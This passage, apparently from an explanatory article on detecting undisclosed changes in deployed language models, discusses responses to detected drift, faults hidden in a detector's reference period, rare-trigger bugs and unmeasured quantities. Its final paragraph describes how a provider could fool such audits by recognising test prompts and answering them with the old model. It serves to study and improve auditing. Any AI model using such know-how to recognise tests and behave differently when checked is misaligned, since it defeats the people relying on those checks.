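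The right response to a detected change depends on its cause. Xie's options include recalibrating, switching to a fallback system, asking for human review and suspending the affected feature. Xie also notes that a change of regime can invalidate earlier calibration, including the reference model used to set the detector's threshold. After a deliberate update, the operator therefore needs a new reference period, and the detector is less reliable until that period is long enough.

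### Changes that raise no alarm

A detector treats any fault already present during its reference period as normal. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. A detector with a reference period from before that discovery would have treated the missing tokens as normal, and could have raised an alarm when the fault was repaired. Only a comparison with an outside standard, such as known correct answers, can reveal such a fault.

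Faults with rare triggers can also escape detection. One of the 2026 bugs affected only Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From then on, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. A fixed prompt in a new conversation would never trigger this bug. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm its cause. An operator can test for known triggers, such as an idle session, but can't list every trigger in advance.

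A third group is changes in quantities the detector does not measure. The outcome comparison in *RADE* does not register an answer that changes from right to wrong, because both count as answers. Tests based on the first token can miss a provider shortening its responses at busy times, because the first token may stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, because most modifications to a model affect the first token too.

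A provider could also hide a change by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the old model. Varying the prompts would make them harder to recognise, but each new prompt needs its own reference answers from before the change.
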